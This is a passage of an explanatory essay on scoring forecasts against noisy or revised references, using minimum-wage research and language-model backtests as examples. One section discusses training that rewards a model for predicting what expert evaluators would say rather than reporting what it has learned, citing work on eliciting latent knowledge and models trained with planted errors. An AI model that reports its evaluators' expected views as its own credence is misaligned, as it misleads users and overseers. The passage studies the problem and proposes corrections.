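New evidence probably explains much of the decline in the 1990s. Brown, Gilroy and Kohen reviewed the research of the 1970s and found roughly twenty studies that tracked teenage employment over time. Most implied that a 10% rise in the minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 1% to 3%. Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage* attributes much of the change in opinion to Card and Krueger's later work on New Jersey. The last column of the table supports this explanation. Between 1990 and 2000, outright agreement about the minimum wage fell by 17 points while support for more equal incomes hardly moved, whereas a general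 shift to the left should have changed both.

That explanation is less secure after 2000. Over the next two decades, support for more equal incomes rose by 26 points while agreement about the minimum wage fell by another 16 points. A study of restaurant jobs can't show that incomes should be more equal, so either economists' values changed or different economists were answering. New research may still have mattered, but the surveys can't separate its influence from that of changing values.

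Changes in who answered could explain part of the ten-point fall in outright agreement between the 2011 and 2020–21 surveys. Economists in business and government went from 35% of respondents to about 25%, but this would explain the whole fall only if all of them had agreed outright and nobody else had. If their rate of agreement was 20 points higher than everyone else's, which is more realistic, it would explain two points. Younger economists could have had a larger effect, since nearly a third of the respondents who gave a date had finished their training in 2010 or later. But if the others still agreed outright at the 2011 rate of 40%, only about 8% of these newcomers could have done so. Some economists therefore probably changed their minds, unless those who chose to respond were unusual.

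Wording matters more when people compare different surveys. FEE, a free-market foundation, criticized a Bloomberg article that compared two surveys of economists on minimum wages. In the first, 90% agreed with a 1976 statement. In the second, 26% of the Clark Center's panel agreed in 2015 that a $15 minimum would "substantially" lower employment. The article said the earlier economists agreed that minimum wages substantially reduce employment, but the 1976 statement refers to unemployment and doesn't contain "substantially".

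In 2021 the panel considered whether a $15 minimum wage "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states", and 45% agreed while 14% disagreed (National Review, 2021). The rise from 26% to 45% doesn't mean the panel had become more worried about job losses. Richard Schmalensee of MIT, for example, gave similar answers in both years, writing "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all" in 2015 and, in 2021, that there would surely be some effect, but perhaps not a large one. Abhijit Banerjee, also of MIT, asked whether a doubling of wages with a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes (Clark Center).

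Since September 2022, the panel's questions have used "measurable" to describe an effect whose direction is clear, even if experts might disagree about whether it is substantial (Clark Center), so the word suits a question about the sign in 2035.

Survey results can also depend on which economists respond. In the American Economic Association survey of 2020–21, 47% of those who stated their politics were liberal or very liberal, and 11% were conservative or very conservative. The Employment Policies Institute's 2026 survey covered 166 economists, of whom 21% were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 23% libertarians, according to The Washington Stand's *Survey of Economists Finds Solid Opposition to Huge Minimum Wage Hikes* (2026). Of these economists, 74% expected a $15 minimum wage to reduce youth employment. About three-quarters opposed it, up from 62% in the Employment Policies Institute's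 *Survey* (2022), even though inflation had since made $15 a smaller increase in real terms. The institute argues against large increases, which may influence who responds.

### Should experts decide?

Experts can weigh a whole literature, including the quality of each study, which a median of published estimates ignores. They can also answer broad questions that no single study covers. A standing panel votes on a known date, and using its verdict keeps the scorer from picking her favourite paper. Experts also seem to have responded to evidence in the 1990s. According to the Cato Institute, Milton Friedman thought empirical studies could narrow disputes over the minimum wage.

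Voting can also cancel out individual mistakes. If 41 economists are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right about 90% of the time.

But economists' errors are not independent. Economists learn from similar textbooks and read the same papers, and many share political views. If the correlation between any two economists' errors is 0.3, the formula used for the Mariel papers implies that 41 economists are equivalent to only about three independent judges, whose majority would be right about 65% of the time. The consensus of the 1970s had this weakness because many economists relied on a few studies that tracked the same national history.

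Deference adds to the correlation, because panellists who summarize other people's research contribute little independent evidence. When the Clark Center put the 2021 question to its European panel, several members answered that the literature was mixed, and Carol Propper of Imperial College London said she didn't know enough about American wages and employment to answer.

Expert consensus is still probably the best available reference for a broad claim such as "minimum wages reduce employment". For a narrower claim, a good randomized trial is better, because its result doesn't depend on what economists thought beforehand. If the scorer uses a panel, she should treat its verdict as a noisy measurement and record how the members voted, because a 51% majority and a 95% majority shouldn't be assigned the same error rates.

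### When the score becomes a training signal

Developers can also train a model to improve its scores. Suppose they ask it whether minimum wages reduce employment but score its answers against experts' verdicts. In the example above, training would push its answer from 0.2 towards 0.34. A voter who asked the model about the minimum wage would then get a forecast of economists' opinions, presented as a credence about the effect on jobs.

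*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned instead of what its evaluators would say. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera so that the video looked normal, people watching would think the diamond was safe, even if the AI's internal calculations represented the theft.

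The developers try to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using examples that people have labelled. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI's calculations imply about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers when people judge correctly, so the developers can't tell from correctly labelled examples which one they have. When people judge wrongly, the human simulator matches the labels better.

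Expert verdicts create the same problem. In the earlier example, experts get 85 claims right and 15 wrong. On the 85, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that predicts the experts. On the other 15, training favours the model that predicts the experts. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if the error rates stay the same.

A language model's credence in a claim about the minimum wage could differ from its credence that experts will endorse the claim, even though it learned about the subject mostly from what people wrote. For example, a model could learn that journals favour significant results, lower its credence in the claim accordingly, and still predict that most economists won't make the same adjustment. For some claims, though, the model may have no knowledge separate from what it has learned about experts' views.

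In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether the correct answer can be recovered from a model that gives a wrong one. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the correct answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, whereas nobody knows whether most policy claims are true.

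Methods that search for truth without using known answers can find something else. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched models' internal activity for a feature that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as truth should. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many other features do the same. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the method could pick up that opinion instead of the truth. An economist's opinion about the minimum wage would also give opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

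Developers can reduce the problem by training only the verdict forecast, not the credence in the claim, on verdicts. They could train the credence on questions with results from lotteries, but the model might still learn to predict the lottery results where they exist and the experts' verdicts everywhere else. The most informative check uses new trials whose results contradict an earlier expert vote. If the model's credences agree with the experts' vote in most of those cases, the model may be predicting the experts, or it may have made the same mistakes from the same evidence. Comparing its credences with its verdict forecasts helps distinguish these explanations only if the two differ.

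## Calculating scores when the reference is noisy or revised

Experts' verdicts are sometimes wrong, and a published estimate almost always differs from the true effect. A scorer who treats either as the truth will get some losses wrong. If she knows how common or how large the errors are, she can often correct the average loss, although the loss on any single question stays uncertain. Meteorologists have the same problem because their records of past weather contain errors. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that ordinary proper scoring rules then favour good forecasts of the records over good forecasts of the weather, and can rank the worse forecaster first.

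### Subtracting the sampling variance

Suppose a model forecasts an own-wage elasticity of −0.2 and the true value is −0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. The scorer doesn't know the true value, but a study gives her an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.15.

Write f for the forecast, θ for the true effect and Y for the estimate, which equals θ plus a sampling error e. Then

(f − Y)² = (f − θ)² − 2(f − θ)e + e²

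Over many repetitions e averages zero, so the middle term drops out. The last term averages σ², the square of the standard error, which statisticians call the sampling variance. The average squared error against the estimate is therefore

(f − θ)² + σ²

In the example, the measured loss averages 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the study's error. Subtracting 0.0225 gives a corrected loss that averages 0.01. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) applies Ferro's general method to a standard weather score and gets the same subtraction.

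The corrected loss on a single question can be negative. If the study reports −0.2, the model's corrected loss is −0.0225. The scorer should keep negative values, because rounding them up to zero would make the average too high.

The subtraction is valid only if the estimate is right on average. If a journal published the study because it found large job losses, subtracting the variance leaves that bias in place. The forecast must also be independent of the study's error. A forecast copied from the study's estimate would have a corrected loss of −0.0225 every time, which is better than the average of zero for a forecast equal to the true effect. The scorer also needs the right variance. In the DACA experiment in section 6, the typical reported standard error implied a variance of about 0.5 squared percentage points, but including the differences between teams raised the total to almost 8.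 A scorer who subtracted only 0.5 would overstate every forecaster's loss by more than 7.

When two forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the reference's error variance lowers both losses equally and can't change their ranking. The correction matters when the questions differ. Ferro warns that changes in the quality of observations can hide real changes in performance. Suppose an old model's true squared error averages 0.04 and a new model's averages 0.02. If the standard errors of the reference studies were 0.1 for the old model and 0.2 for the new one, the uncorrected losses would be 0.05 and 0.06, and the new model would wrongly appear worse.

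### What a forecast interval should cover

An economist might state a 90% interval for the true elasticity, such as −0.31 to +0.01, instead of a single number. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is 0.10. The study that will supply the reference has a standard error of 0.15, so the gap between her central forecast and the reported estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18.

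Even if she is perfectly calibrated, her interval will contain the reported estimate only about 64% of the time. A scorer who counted the misses would wrongly call her overconfident. To contain the reported estimate 90% of the time, an interval would have to run from about −0.45 to +0.15.

The scorer should ask for an interval for the true effect, because that is what people who consult a model want to know, and widen it herself once she knows the study's standard error. If she asked about the reported estimate instead, the forecaster would have to guess how large the study will be, and the answer would mix uncertainty about the labour market with uncertainty about the research. If she asks about the true effect but scores the answer against the raw estimate, she rewards forecasters who exaggerate their uncertainty. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes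 this problem and shows that adding the reference's noise to the forecast before applying a proper rule makes the rule proper again. Scores from references with different amounts of noise still aren't comparable.

Weather forecasters widen their forecasts in this way. A rain gauge measures one spot, while a forecasting model may predict the average over many square kilometres. Ben Bouallegue (2020), in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Forecasts*, argues that ignoring this mismatch encourages forecasters to predict erroneous observations and misleads people who compare forecasting systems. An ECMWF memo with the same title reports that allowing for the mismatch greatly changes estimates of reliability and skill. A study of one state's restaurants is a similarly local measurement of a national effect, so the scorer should widen the interval for that mismatch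 as well as for sampling error.

### Correcting a yes/no verdict

Subtracting a variance doesn't work for verdicts, because their errors don't average zero. If a claim is true, experts can err only by saying no. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction that does work, which they later developed further with Juntao Wang. It needs the false-yes rate a and the false-no rate b, which section 8 explained how to estimate. Write L₁ for the loss the credence would have if the claim were true and L₀ for the loss if it were false. The corrected loss is

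- after a yes: [(1 − a)L₁ − bL₀] / (1 − a − b)
- after a no: [(1 − b)L₀ − aL₁] / (1 − a − b)

Take a credence of 0.8, so that L₁ is 0.04 and L₀ is 0.64, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The scorer wants one number to assign after a yes and another after a no, such that they average 0.04 when the claim is true and 0.64 when it is false. True claims get a yes 90% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, so this is a pair of equations:

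0.9 × yes + 0.1 × no = 0.04

0.2 × yes + 0.8 × no = 0.64

The only solution is about −0.046 after a yes and 0.811 after a no, which is what the formulas give.

| Credence of 0.8 | Uncorrected loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| After a yes verdict | 0.04 | −0.046 |
| After a no verdict | 0.64 | 0.811 |
| Average if the claim is true | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average if the claim is false | 0.52 | 0.64 |

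Without the correction, expert errors narrow the gap between the average losses for true and false claims from 0.60 to 0.42. The correction restores the gap by making the loss after each verdict more extreme.

The corrected rule also removes the incentive to predict the experts' verdict. In section 8, a model with a credence of 0.2 could lower its expected loss by reporting 0.34, its credence in a yes verdict. Under the corrected rule, its expected loss is 0.16 if it reports 0.2 and about 0.18 if it reports 0.34. Liu and Chen prove that the corrected rule is strictly proper whenever the original rule is.

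### Wrong error rates and shared mistakes

This guarantee depends on the scorer knowing the error rates. In section 8, a false-yes rate of 20% estimated from 30 false claims had a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. Suppose the true false-yes rate is 20%, and the scorer correctly assumes a false-no rate of 10% but sets the false-yes rate, a, at one end of that interval. For the model with a credence of 0.2, the probability of a yes verdict is still 0.34. Its best report becomes (0.34 − a) / (0.9 − a), or zero if this is negative.

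| Assumed false-yes rate | Average corrected loss for a credence of 0.8 in a false claim | Best report when the real credence is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 39% | 0.86 | 0 |

Assuming too few expert errors leaves most of the incentive to predict the experts' judgments, while assuming too many rewards a model for exaggerating its disagreement with them. When the error rates are this uncertain, the scorer should calculate the corrected losses at both ends of the interval and check whether the ranking of models changes.

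The correction also assumes that experts are no more likely to err on the claims the model gets wrong than on other claims. This assumption may fail, because a language model and a panel of economists may have learned from the same flawed papers. Suppose experts wrongly say yes to 20% of a set of false claims, and the model gives 0.8 to exactly those claims and 0.2 to the rest. Its true average loss is 0.16, but its corrected loss averages −0.11. The true loss cannot be negative, so a corrected average well below zero over many claims suggests that the model shares the experts' mistakes or that the error rates are wrong. A smaller overlap in mistakes would also lower the corrected loss, but not far enough below zero to reveal the problem.

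As the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected losses become very large. With both rates at 45%, a credence of 0.8 has a corrected loss of −2.66 after a yes and 3.34 after a no. These still average 0.04 for true claims, but the scorer would need about 3,600 such claims to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.05, compared with about 26 under the original rates. If experts say yes to 60% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the rates sum to exactly 1, and the verdict contains no information about whether the claim is true.

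### Noise, bias and the ranking of forecasters

A theorem by Witkowski and colleagues covers any *proxy*, a quantity the scorer uses because the outcome itself is unavailable. If θ now stands for the event's true probability, quadratic scoring against a proxy is strictly proper exactly when the proxy's average, given θ, equals θ. They call such a proxy unbiased, and it can differ from θ on any particular question as long as its errors average out. They acknowledge that a proxy built from other people's forecasts will be slightly biased in practice (a later section describes their test of one).

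Liu and Chen's correction is equivalent to replacing the biased verdict with an unbiased proxy. With the rates above, each yes becomes 8/7 and each no becomes −2/7. These values average 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1 for true claims and 0 for false claims. Squared error against them differs from the corrected loss only by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast, so the two methods give the same expected ranking.

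The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two numerical forecasters. Let one report f and the other g, and let the reference Y average θ + c, where θ is again the true effect and c is the bias. The difference between their squared errors is

(f − Y)² − (g − Y)² = f² − g² − 2Y(f − g)

The difference between two forecasts' squared errors, (f − Y)² − (g − Y)², depends on the reference Y only through the term −2Y(f − g). If Y averages the true value θ, the expected difference is the same as it would be against θ. If Y averages θ + c, the expected difference shifts by −2c(f − g).

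For example, suppose the true elasticity is −0.10, Ann forecasts −0.15 and Ben forecasts −0.30. Ann's true squared error is 0.0375 lower than Ben's. Publication bias pushes the average reference down to −0.25, so c is −0.15. The shift is −2 × (−0.15) × 0.15 = 0.045, which puts Ben ahead by 0.0075. The ranking reverses whenever bias pushes the average reference below −0.225, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

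Random noise in the reference can obscure Ann's lead, but its effect averages out over many questions. If the reference is unbiased with a standard error of 0.15, noise gives the difference between Ann's and Ben's losses a standard deviation of 0.045 on each question, which is more than Ann's real lead. After about six independent questions like this one, her expected lead would be twice its standard error. If the reference's standard error were 0.30, this would take about 23 questions. More questions don't reduce a bias that all the references share, and only make the scorer more confident in the wrong ranking.

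These results depend on the scorer using squared error or a related rule. Financial economists can't observe a share's true volatility, so they needed to know which rules they could trust when scoring forecasts against a proxy. According to *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021), Andrew Patton proved in 2011 that squared error preserves the expected ranking of forecasts under any unbiased proxy. In *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) showed that squared error also preserves the expected difference between the forecasts' scores, and that absolute error, the distance between forecast and reference, preserves neither.

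Absolute error can favor the wrong forecast when the reference is noisy. Suppose the true effect is zero and the reference is −0.1 four times in five and +0.4 the rest of the time, so that it averages zero. A forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 0.16, while a forecast of −0.1 has an average of 0.10 and so scores better. Squared error ranks the two correctly, averaging 0.04 for the forecast of zero and 0.05 for the forecast of −0.1.

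### Fractional resolution

A scorer can resolve a claim to a probability instead of a yes or a no. The Oregon estimate was that Medicaid lowered depression by 9.2 points (interval 1.6 to 16.7). If the scorer treats all effects as equally likely beforehand, the probability that depression fell at all is about 99%. The economist who gave that claim 60% then has a loss of 0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.162, close to the 0.16 she had when the claim resolved yes. A scorer who had expected effects to lie within 5 points of zero about two-thirds of the time would still arrive at 97%.

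The fraction matters more for a claim with a threshold. The probability that depression fell by at least 5 points is about 86%, so a 60% credence in that claim has a loss of 0.19. The probability that average blood pressure fell, a claim left unscored in section 5, is about 66%.

Fractions like 66% are risky to score against because they depend heavily on what the scorer assumed at the start. If half of all claims are true, and the expert verdicts have error rates of 20% and 10%, a claim is true with probability 82% after a yes and 11% after a no. When claims are resolved to these fractions, a model that gives 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one has an average loss slightly above 0.25, which is worse than the loss of exactly 0.25 for a model that always gives 50%.

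The reason is that the fraction averages about 0.75 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones. The fraction is a well-calibrated probability for someone who has seen only the verdict, but a biased proxy in the sense of Witkowski and colleagues' theorem. Scoring against it pulls every report towards the scorer's starting assumption of 50%.

In meteorology, Naveau and Bessac propose a version of this method that averages a forecast's score over the possible values of the true weather, given the observation. They prove that the averaged score has the same mean as Ferro's correction and never a higher variance. Their proof holds the forecast fixed while the weather varies, so the result doesn't cover a forecaster that has more information about each case than the scorer's starting assumptions contain, and a model worth testing may be such a forecaster.

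Fractional resolution is therefore safest when the evidence is strong enough to give nearly the same fraction under any reasonable starting assumption, as with depression in Oregon. For deaths in Oregon, the fraction would be little more than the scorer's opinion, so the claim should stay open. When the reference is a verdict with known error rates, Liu and Chen's correction is the better choice.

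### Scoring each dated version

References also change after the scorer has used them. Economic statistics are the best-documented case. US statisticians revise GDP as they receive tax returns and the results of a business census held every five years. According to Hoga and Dimitriadis, the first three published figures for the first quarter of 2008 showed growth, but the version available in September 2020 showed a decline of almost 2.5%. A 70% credence that the economy would grow that quarter had a Brier loss of 0.09 on the early figures and 0.49 on the later one.

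Later versions of GDP data are usually better references. Hoga and Dimitriadis tested this by comparing forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead. The most recent forecast should score best because its makers knew more, and it did against every version of the data. In all 12 comparisons, the statistical evidence that it was better was stronger when the forecasts were scored against the latest version than against the first.

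The choice of data version can also determine whether a method appears to work. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tried to correct known biases in forecasts of US corporate profits. The corrections reduced errors significantly only when the target was the most recent version of the data. Ramon (2023) measured the error that results from arbitrarily choosing the observational reference for seasonal weather forecasts.

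Clements and Galvão (2018) use the term "data maturity" for the number of revisions a figure has been through. Research on policy effects matures less predictably. A GDP revision measures the same quarter with better records, whereas a new version of Dube and Zipperer's repository adds studies of other places and periods, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than the previous version.

A scorer can check an early version of the reference for bias by testing whether its revisions were predictable. If the early version is unbiased, nobody should be able to predict the direction of its revisions. Hoga and Dimitriadis ran 75 tests of this kind on pairs of GDP measures and found a significant result in only two, fewer than chance would normally produce. The minimum wage repository might not pass. Its newer studies tend to find elasticities closer to zero, so a forecaster could have predicted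 the direction of change, and either the older studies or the newer ones may be biased. The test can't detect a bias that every version shares.

To deal with revisions, the scorer should save a dated copy of every version of the reference and calculate the losses on each. This is possible for US GDP because the Philadelphia Fed publishes all the past versions. Its *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* also includes the forecasts and outcomes behind its accuracy figures, so others can repeat the calculation. Before seeing any credences, the scorer must also name the version that will decide the score.

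The table gives an imaginary example in which Ann forecasts an elasticity of −0.10, Ben forecasts −0.25, and the scorer has named the 2029 version as the one that decides the scores. Each loss is the squared error minus the sampling variance.

| Version | Estimate | Standard error | Ann's corrected loss | Ben's corrected loss | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.0029 | −0.0224 | Ben, by 0.0195 |
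| 2028 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.0064 | −0.0019 | Ann, by 0.0045 |
| 2029 (deciding) | −0.12 | 0.06 | −0.0032 | 0.0133 | Ann, by 0.0165 |

Ann wins, but the scorer should publish all three rows, because a reader who saw only the last would not know that Ben led in 2027. Noise in the 2027 estimate gives the difference between the two losses a standard deviation of 0.045, more than twice Ben's lead. By 2029 the standard deviation is 0.018, still slightly more than Ann's lead, so this question alone can't show which of them is the better forecaster.

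## Testing models on results published after their training

The corrections for noisy references fail if a language model was trained on the reference study, because it can repeat the study's estimate, errors included. The usual safeguard is a *backtest*, in which the scorer asks a model to predict findings that became public after its knowledge cutoff. The findings are already available, so she can score the predictions the same day.

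In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say the best test is still to collect forecasts on open questions and wait. They describe several ways a backtest can reveal the answers.

### How results leak into a backtest

The relevant date for a study is when any of its findings first became public, in whatever form, which is often years before journal publication. Clemens and Hunt's paper on the Mariel boatlift appeared in a journal in 2019, but its working paper was public in May 2017. A model trained in 2018 might therefore have reproduced the journal article's findings from its training data instead of predicting them.

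Before testing models on new economics papers, Vivalt checked whether the papers' findings had already been disclosed. Seminar and conference abstracts had revealed findings from three experiments, slides and a programme report had revealed findings from two more, and a preprint had reported one arm of another. Vivalt dropped one paper because press coverage quoted its author on the same subject, even though the author might have been describing a different study.

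A study's plan can also contain pilot results. In Vivalt's sample, the plan for an audit of nursing homes reported that a pilot had found racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in three outcomes. It is fair for a model to use these results, since a human forecaster would too, but its accuracy is then weak evidence of how well it would predict the effects of a policy that nobody has piloted.

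A model can contain information from after its stated knowledge cutoff. Developers state cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and some cutoffs cover only the main stage of training. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They accept that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A scorer can avoid this uncertainty by using only results published after the model's release, or reduce it by using only results published at least several months after the cutoff.

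A gap between "before" and "after" questions helps only if it starts from the latest training cutoff among the models tested. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) left six months between the two sets of questions, which they took from Polymarket. They counted a question as safe if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025, a date they based on the earliest cutoff among four versions of Anthropic's Claude. According to their table, the other three cutoffs fall between July 2025 and January 2026, so those models may have seen some of the answers.

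Web search creates another leak. Search engines let users limit results by date, but pages change without getting a new date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January–September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the prize committee announced that October.

Search results can leak later information even when every page is old, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid pandemic. A search for old papers on minimum wages might likewise favour those that later research supported. The simplest defence is to turn search off. A scorer who wants to allow it can build an archive of reliably dated pages and use a search method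 that hasn't learned from later data, although that method may find less.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a scorer in 2026 includes the question "Will a journal report job losses from this law by 2030?" because it has already resolved. It could only have resolved this early if the answer was "yes", so a model can infer the answer from the fact that the question appears in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another could be inferred this way. Scorers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could by now have confirmed either answer.

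Questions written from a study's results contain subtler clues to the answer. Few people would ask whether a school phone ban reduced bullying among girls in rural schools unless a study had found that it did. A question writer who has seen only the study's plan can't give this kind of hint.

### Vivalt's test on registered studies

Vivalt followed this approach with plans from the American Economic Association's trial registry and the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers post study plans. A search produced 100 candidate records. In 39 of them, the plan was detailed enough and the findings first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, reviewed them. Neither model received the papers. One question asks by how many percentage points a set of pricing rules would change the probability that a shop visitor buys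 something.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Questions written from the plans | 14,103 |
| A result in the paper matches the question | 5,307 |
| The result can be put on a common scale | 3,171 |
| The result is a treatment effect, not a background statistic | 3,068 |
| Question and result correspond closely enough | 1,519 |
| Questions about how effects vary with a continuous characteristic removed | 1,459 |

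About one question in ten was kept, from 36 papers. Most of the others were excluded because the paper reported no result that clearly answered them. The reviewers who judged the matches couldn't see the forecasts, so they couldn't favour questions that the models had got right. The remaining questions may still be unrepresentative, because researchers chose which results to report.

The common scale is the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. If pupils' test scores have an SD of 15 points and tutoring raises them by 3 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. Vivalt squared the gap between each forecast and the reported effect, averaged the squares within each paper, and then averaged across papers.

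The models had no web access and answered only questions from papers released after their stated cutoffs. For Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The table compares all six models on those questions.

| Forecaster | Training data or knowledge ends | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
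| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

Astra's error was about half that of a forecaster who always predicted zero. After Vivalt subtracted the studies' sampling variance where standard errors were available, Astra's error was 0.015 and the zero forecast's was 0.038. Astra's median miss was 0.053 SD, or about 0.8 points on the test in the example.

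The dates in the table help show whether leaked results explain this accuracy. Opus 4.6, whose training data end eight months before the first of these papers appeared, did almost as well as Astra, whose cutoff was the day before the test period began. If Astra had relied heavily on leaked results, it should have beaten Opus 4.6 by more. GPT-5.1 beat both simple forecasts even with a 19-month gap after its cutoff. Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, up to half the sample, in case those had leaked. The models still did better than the average effect in the remaining papers.

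Each model also gave an 80% interval for every result. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside their intervals, close to the intended 80%. For GPT-5.1, only 65.3% did. Results with wider intervals tended to have larger errors, so the intervals helped identify which results were hard to predict.

These intervals are for the reported estimate, so good coverage doesn't prove that a model is calibrated about the true effect. Vivalt also didn't score credences in yes/no claims, although a scorer could derive them from the forecasts. If a model forecasts 0.10 SD with an 80% interval from −0.03 to 0.23, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve, the implied probability that the reported effect will be positive is about 84%. Scoring such probabilities with the Brier loss would make the test more like scoring the 70% credence about minimum wages.

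### How far the result can be trusted

Vivalt is the paper's only author, and language models did much of the writing and checking of questions. Astra reviewed the questions it later answered, which is not ideal, although it hadn't seen the results.

The small number of papers is a bigger problem. Of Astra's 862 questions, 594 came from two papers, the nursing-home audit and a study of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil. Both papers' plans contained pilot findings. Because every paper had equal weight, these two couldn't dominate the average. When Vivalt left out all papers with pilot findings in their plans, 251 questions from 18 papers remained. Astra's error rose slightly, to 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero.

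It is less clear that the models can beat a careful reader of past research. Vivalt took 47 combinations of a development programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same combination. The mean squared error was 0.095, far worse than the models', but the effects in that older collection were larger. After Vivalt rescaled them, the error fell to 0.035. No model had a statistically significant lead over this rescaled benchmark on the questions from May onwards, though four of the five eligible models did on the larger sample that started in February.

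Randomized trials, which made up 37 of the original 39 studies, are also unusually well suited to forecasting. When researchers assign a treatment by lottery, adding or dropping a control variable seldom changes the estimate much, whereas in the Mariel dispute such choices could remove most of the effect. The trials also had detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a minimum wage rise won't supply a research plan.

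### Why other tests give different results

Language models had already done well at predicting how people respond to surveys. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people who saw each version of a survey, then compared the answers between versions to get a predicted effect. In the working paper, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects.

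The final version, which *Nature* published in 2026 with Ashokkumar as first author, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation between predicted and measured effects stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain it. The correlation was lower in 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that test many treatments at once. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of effects.

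A high correlation can hide exaggerated predictions. If the real effects are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and a model predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the correlation is perfect. But each prediction misses by the full size of the effect, so the squared error is the same as for a model that always predicts zero. Such a model could rank policies correctly and still give far too much credence to large job losses. Vivalt found less exaggeration in newer models. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the reported effect was 0.086 SD higher on average.

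In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models the coarser task of saying whether studies in economics and finance had reported a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect or mixed effects. Most of the studies were old enough to be in the training data, so they also ran a check on 101 questions about working papers issued after August 2025. Average accuracy was 72% on these questions, compared with 75% on the 415 older questions of the same type.

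The small drop is some evidence against memorization but little evidence of forecasting skill, because each of these questions gave the models the sign of a related finding. On the older set, a model that copied that sign would have been right 70% of the time. When the related finding had the opposite sign from the correct answer, seeing it lowered the models' accuracy from 56% to 44%. A model that has read about job losses in one state could similarly make a wrong prediction about another state with a different labour market.

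The models correctly identified only 19% of the findings of no significant effect, compared with 78% of the positive ones. This gap is partly due to the format, which asks for a single answer. Suppose 10% of findings are null and the question contains no clue about which. A perfectly calibrated model would give "no significant effect" a probability of 10% every time and never choose it as its answer, so it would identify none of the null findings. Asking for a probability for each answer would show whether the models underrate null results, which matters for disputes such as the one over minimum wages, where many studies detect no effect.

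The worst results come from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances and asked models, among other things, whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. On advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 answered these questions correctly 49.1% of the time, while answering "no" to everything would have been right 57% of the time. All the models were overconfident on these questions. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when it had to pick which of four technical approaches would succeed.

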